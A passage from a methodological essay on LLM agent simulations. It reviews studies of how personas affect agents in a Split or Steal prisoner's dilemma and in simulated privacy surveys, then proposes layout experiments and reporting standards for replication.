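*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the ruthless trader example. Split or Steal is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, in which "split" means cooperate and "steal" means defect. The two players exchange a few sentences before each of 15 rounds. The researchers wrote 20 personas into the system message, including a forgiving grocer, a self-interested car salesman and a bar security guard who retaliates when betrayed. Four small open models (Ministral 3 3B, phi4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B) played these characters in European Portuguese. Their opponent was always GPT-4.1 mini, whose prompt gave it no strategy.

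Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Generous and dutiful personas cooperated most consistently. The "analytical" personas stole most often from a cooperating opponent, and the self-interested ones came second. Among the models, Ministral and phi4 split nearly all the time whoever they were playing, while the two Gemma models varied more.

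A selfish persona makes some models play more selfishly, but less than one might expect, even though the system message told the agents to decide based on who they were, "not what seems fair". The persona account offers an explanation. If the Assistant's manner persists when a model plays a role, as it does in simulated customers, a small model playing a selfish salesman will still be rather nice.

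No agent played without a persona, so the experiment can't show how much the personas contributed. There were 160 sessions for 160 combinations of 20 personas, four models and two temperature settings, so each combination had only one game. The analytical group contained just two personas, so a few unusual games could have put it first. The paper describes these differences without effect sizes or significance tests. The opponent also adapted to the agent, so each score depends on both models. Gemma 3's template has no system slot, so that model presumably received its persona in a user turn.

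### When a better persona makes the answers worse

Researchers often try to make simulated people more realistic by telling the model more about them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* that the same extra detail can improve one measurement and worsen another. They turned 15 published studies of people into 30 tests and ran them on 12 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Some tests cover attitudes, such as how worried people say they are about data collection, and others cover behaviour, such as whether people reveal more on a casual website than on a formal one.

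The personas were of four kinds: demographic facts alone, an invented life story, a general outlook on security and privacy, or traits that fit the particular test. One persona of the last kind was a man who quickly accepts an app's requests when the app seems useful. These test-specific personas got the best average score for behaviour, 58.55 out of 100, and the worst for attitudes, 54.46. Personas with a general outlook scored 71.87 for attitudes.

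One question was whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. When agents were given a general outlook, 461 of 759 gave the highest answer, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not having a shredder. When they were given test-specific personas, 754 of 759 gave the highest answer. These personas emphasised privacy so strongly that they removed nearly all the variety of a real population.

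Another test measured whether a visible link to a privacy policy makes people more willing to give real information. Agents with a general outlook almost always gave false information, with or without the link. Agents with test-specific personas all lied when there was no link, but only 21 of 100 did when there was one. Here the extra detail in the personas made the agents notice the link.

The harm to attitudes is better established than the benefit for behaviour. The gap in attitudes is 17 points, on a score that measures how far the simulated answers are from the human ones. In behaviour, the test-specific personas led the next best by only 1.9 points, and the score itself is odd. If $r$ is how many times more common the behaviour is in the condition where people show more of it, then for $r$ between 1 and 100

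$$\text{score} = 50 + 50\,\frac{\ln r}{\ln 100}.$$

A simulation with no effect ($r = 1$) gets 50 points. The formula doesn't include the size of the human effect, so a simulation that exaggerates the effect scores higher than one that matches it. The agents whose lies fell from 100 to 21 could be exaggerating the human effect or matching it.

Li and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they asked agents to weigh costs and benefits as busy people do. On average, this raised the scores for behaviour by about 3 points and lowered those for attitudes by about 2. One agent had given the top rating to a statement that it was extremely motivated to protect its data, but with the new prompt it chose the middle of the scale and talked about convenience. People tend to answer such questions idealistically and then act for convenience, so a prompt that makes an agent's behaviour more realistic can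 also make its survey answers less accurate as a simulation of people's answers.

### Comparing layouts with the game held fixed

These studies vary the persona, the story, the model or the platform's rules, but each presents past events in only one way. None compares prompt layouts while holding the game fixed, so the effects of layout described earlier remain predictions for games like the prisoner's dilemma.

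A direct test would be fairly cheap. A researcher could take a set of histories $h$, such as two rounds of cooperation followed by a betrayal, write each one out as a conversation, a table and a story, and compare

$$p(\text{cooperate} \mid L_{\text{conv}}(h)), \quad p(\text{cooperate} \mid L_{\text{table}}(h)), \quad p(\text{cooperate} \mid L_{\text{story}}(h)),$$

where $L$ is the program that turns a history into a prompt. Since the history is fixed, the only difference is the presentation. Adding the agent's past reasoning to the table would show how much of any difference comes from that. A plain story that uses the words "cooperate" and "defect" would help to separate the form of a story from its associations.

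Whole games would still be necessary, because small differences can grow over many rounds. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of cooperating in each round with one prompt layout and a 95% chance with another, and its partner never forgives a defection. Over 15 rounds, the chance that the agent never defects is 86% with the first layout and 46% with the second. A researcher who looked only at final scores might conclude that these were two agents with quite different characters.

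### What a simulation can claim

Simulations allow experiments that would be impossible with people. Researchers can give 800 agents a new attitude to risk, or erase their memory of a game and have them play it again with one word changed. They can also rotate models among personas, as Roytburg and Ippolito did, to separate the effects of the model and the persona, which always come together on an actual platform. Simulations also get some things right. Okada's agents moved towards their partners, as people do, and about a quarter of the scores in Li and colleagues' tests were 80 or higher.

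People are also sensitive to presentation. Many of the studies behind Li and colleagues' tests are about this, such as the effect of a casual website on what people reveal. So a model's sensitivity to layout isn't a decisive objection. The problem is that the model may be sensitive to different things from people. A person playing a game on a screen encounters no equivalent of the difference between an assistant turn and a row in a table, so a result that depends on that difference is about the prompt.

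A simulation that looks plausible, or even matches human averages, is therefore not enough to support claims about people. Okada's agents reached roughly the same outcomes as people but without the same give and take, and they would probably respond differently from people to a partner who suddenly changed course. Li and colleagues think that simulations can already help to suggest hypotheses and possible problems with a product, but shouldn't be used to estimate how many people will adopt it, which seems about right. They also found that larger models weren't reliably better, with GPT-4.1 Nano ahead of GPT-4.1, so progress in general ability may not fix these problems by itself.

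Claims about deployed agents are easier to justify in one respect, because the simulation can use the same model that a company deploys. But the prompt layout has to match too. A purchasing agent usually works in a long conversation that includes tool calls and its own earlier turns, so an experiment in which the same model reads a fresh table each round may be weak evidence of whether that agent will retaliate against a supplier. Sensitivity to layout is also a useful finding for deployed agents, since a company could choose the layout that makes its agent behave better.

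A result deserves more confidence if it holds across several prompt layouts, several models and reworded personas. Most of the results above have passed only one or two of these tests.

### What authors need to report

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts and keeps track of its state. Papers on simulations usually name the model. The harness needs the same care, because it determines what stands to the right of the bar. To repeat a result, another researcher needs at least the following:

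- The exact version of the model, the chat template, the temperature and whether reasoning was on. Roytburg and Ippolito switched off Qwen's reasoning and used a custom template for Gemma, so "the effect of the model" includes those choices.
- One complete prompt from late in a run, with the role of each part. A template with empty slots doesn't show what 179 rows of history look like.
- What happened to the agent's earlier outputs: whether the program kept them whole, kept only the moves, removed the reasoning or cut off old rounds.
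- The number of calls per round, and whether each call could see the answer to the one before.
- The full text of every persona, including those that the researchers tried and dropped, and how they chose among them.
- Anything that the program changed or retried. In the Split or Steal study, it had an agent's message rewritten if it was too similar to an earlier one, so the opponent sometimes read different words from those the agent first wrote.
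- The prompt and model of the partner, and the result for agents without a persona.
- The number of independent runs for each combination. Rounds within a game depend on each other, so 2,400 rounds from 160 games are much weaker evidence than 2,400 games.

Okada and colleagues come closest to this. They published their prompts and code, the exact copy of the model, the version of the software that ran it, the temperature and the length limits. They also ran 100 agents without a persona. Anyone with a suitable graphics processor could rerun their 800 agents with the table rewritten as a conversation and see whether the agents start to respond to their partners. The original runs took 15.4 hours on one such processor.
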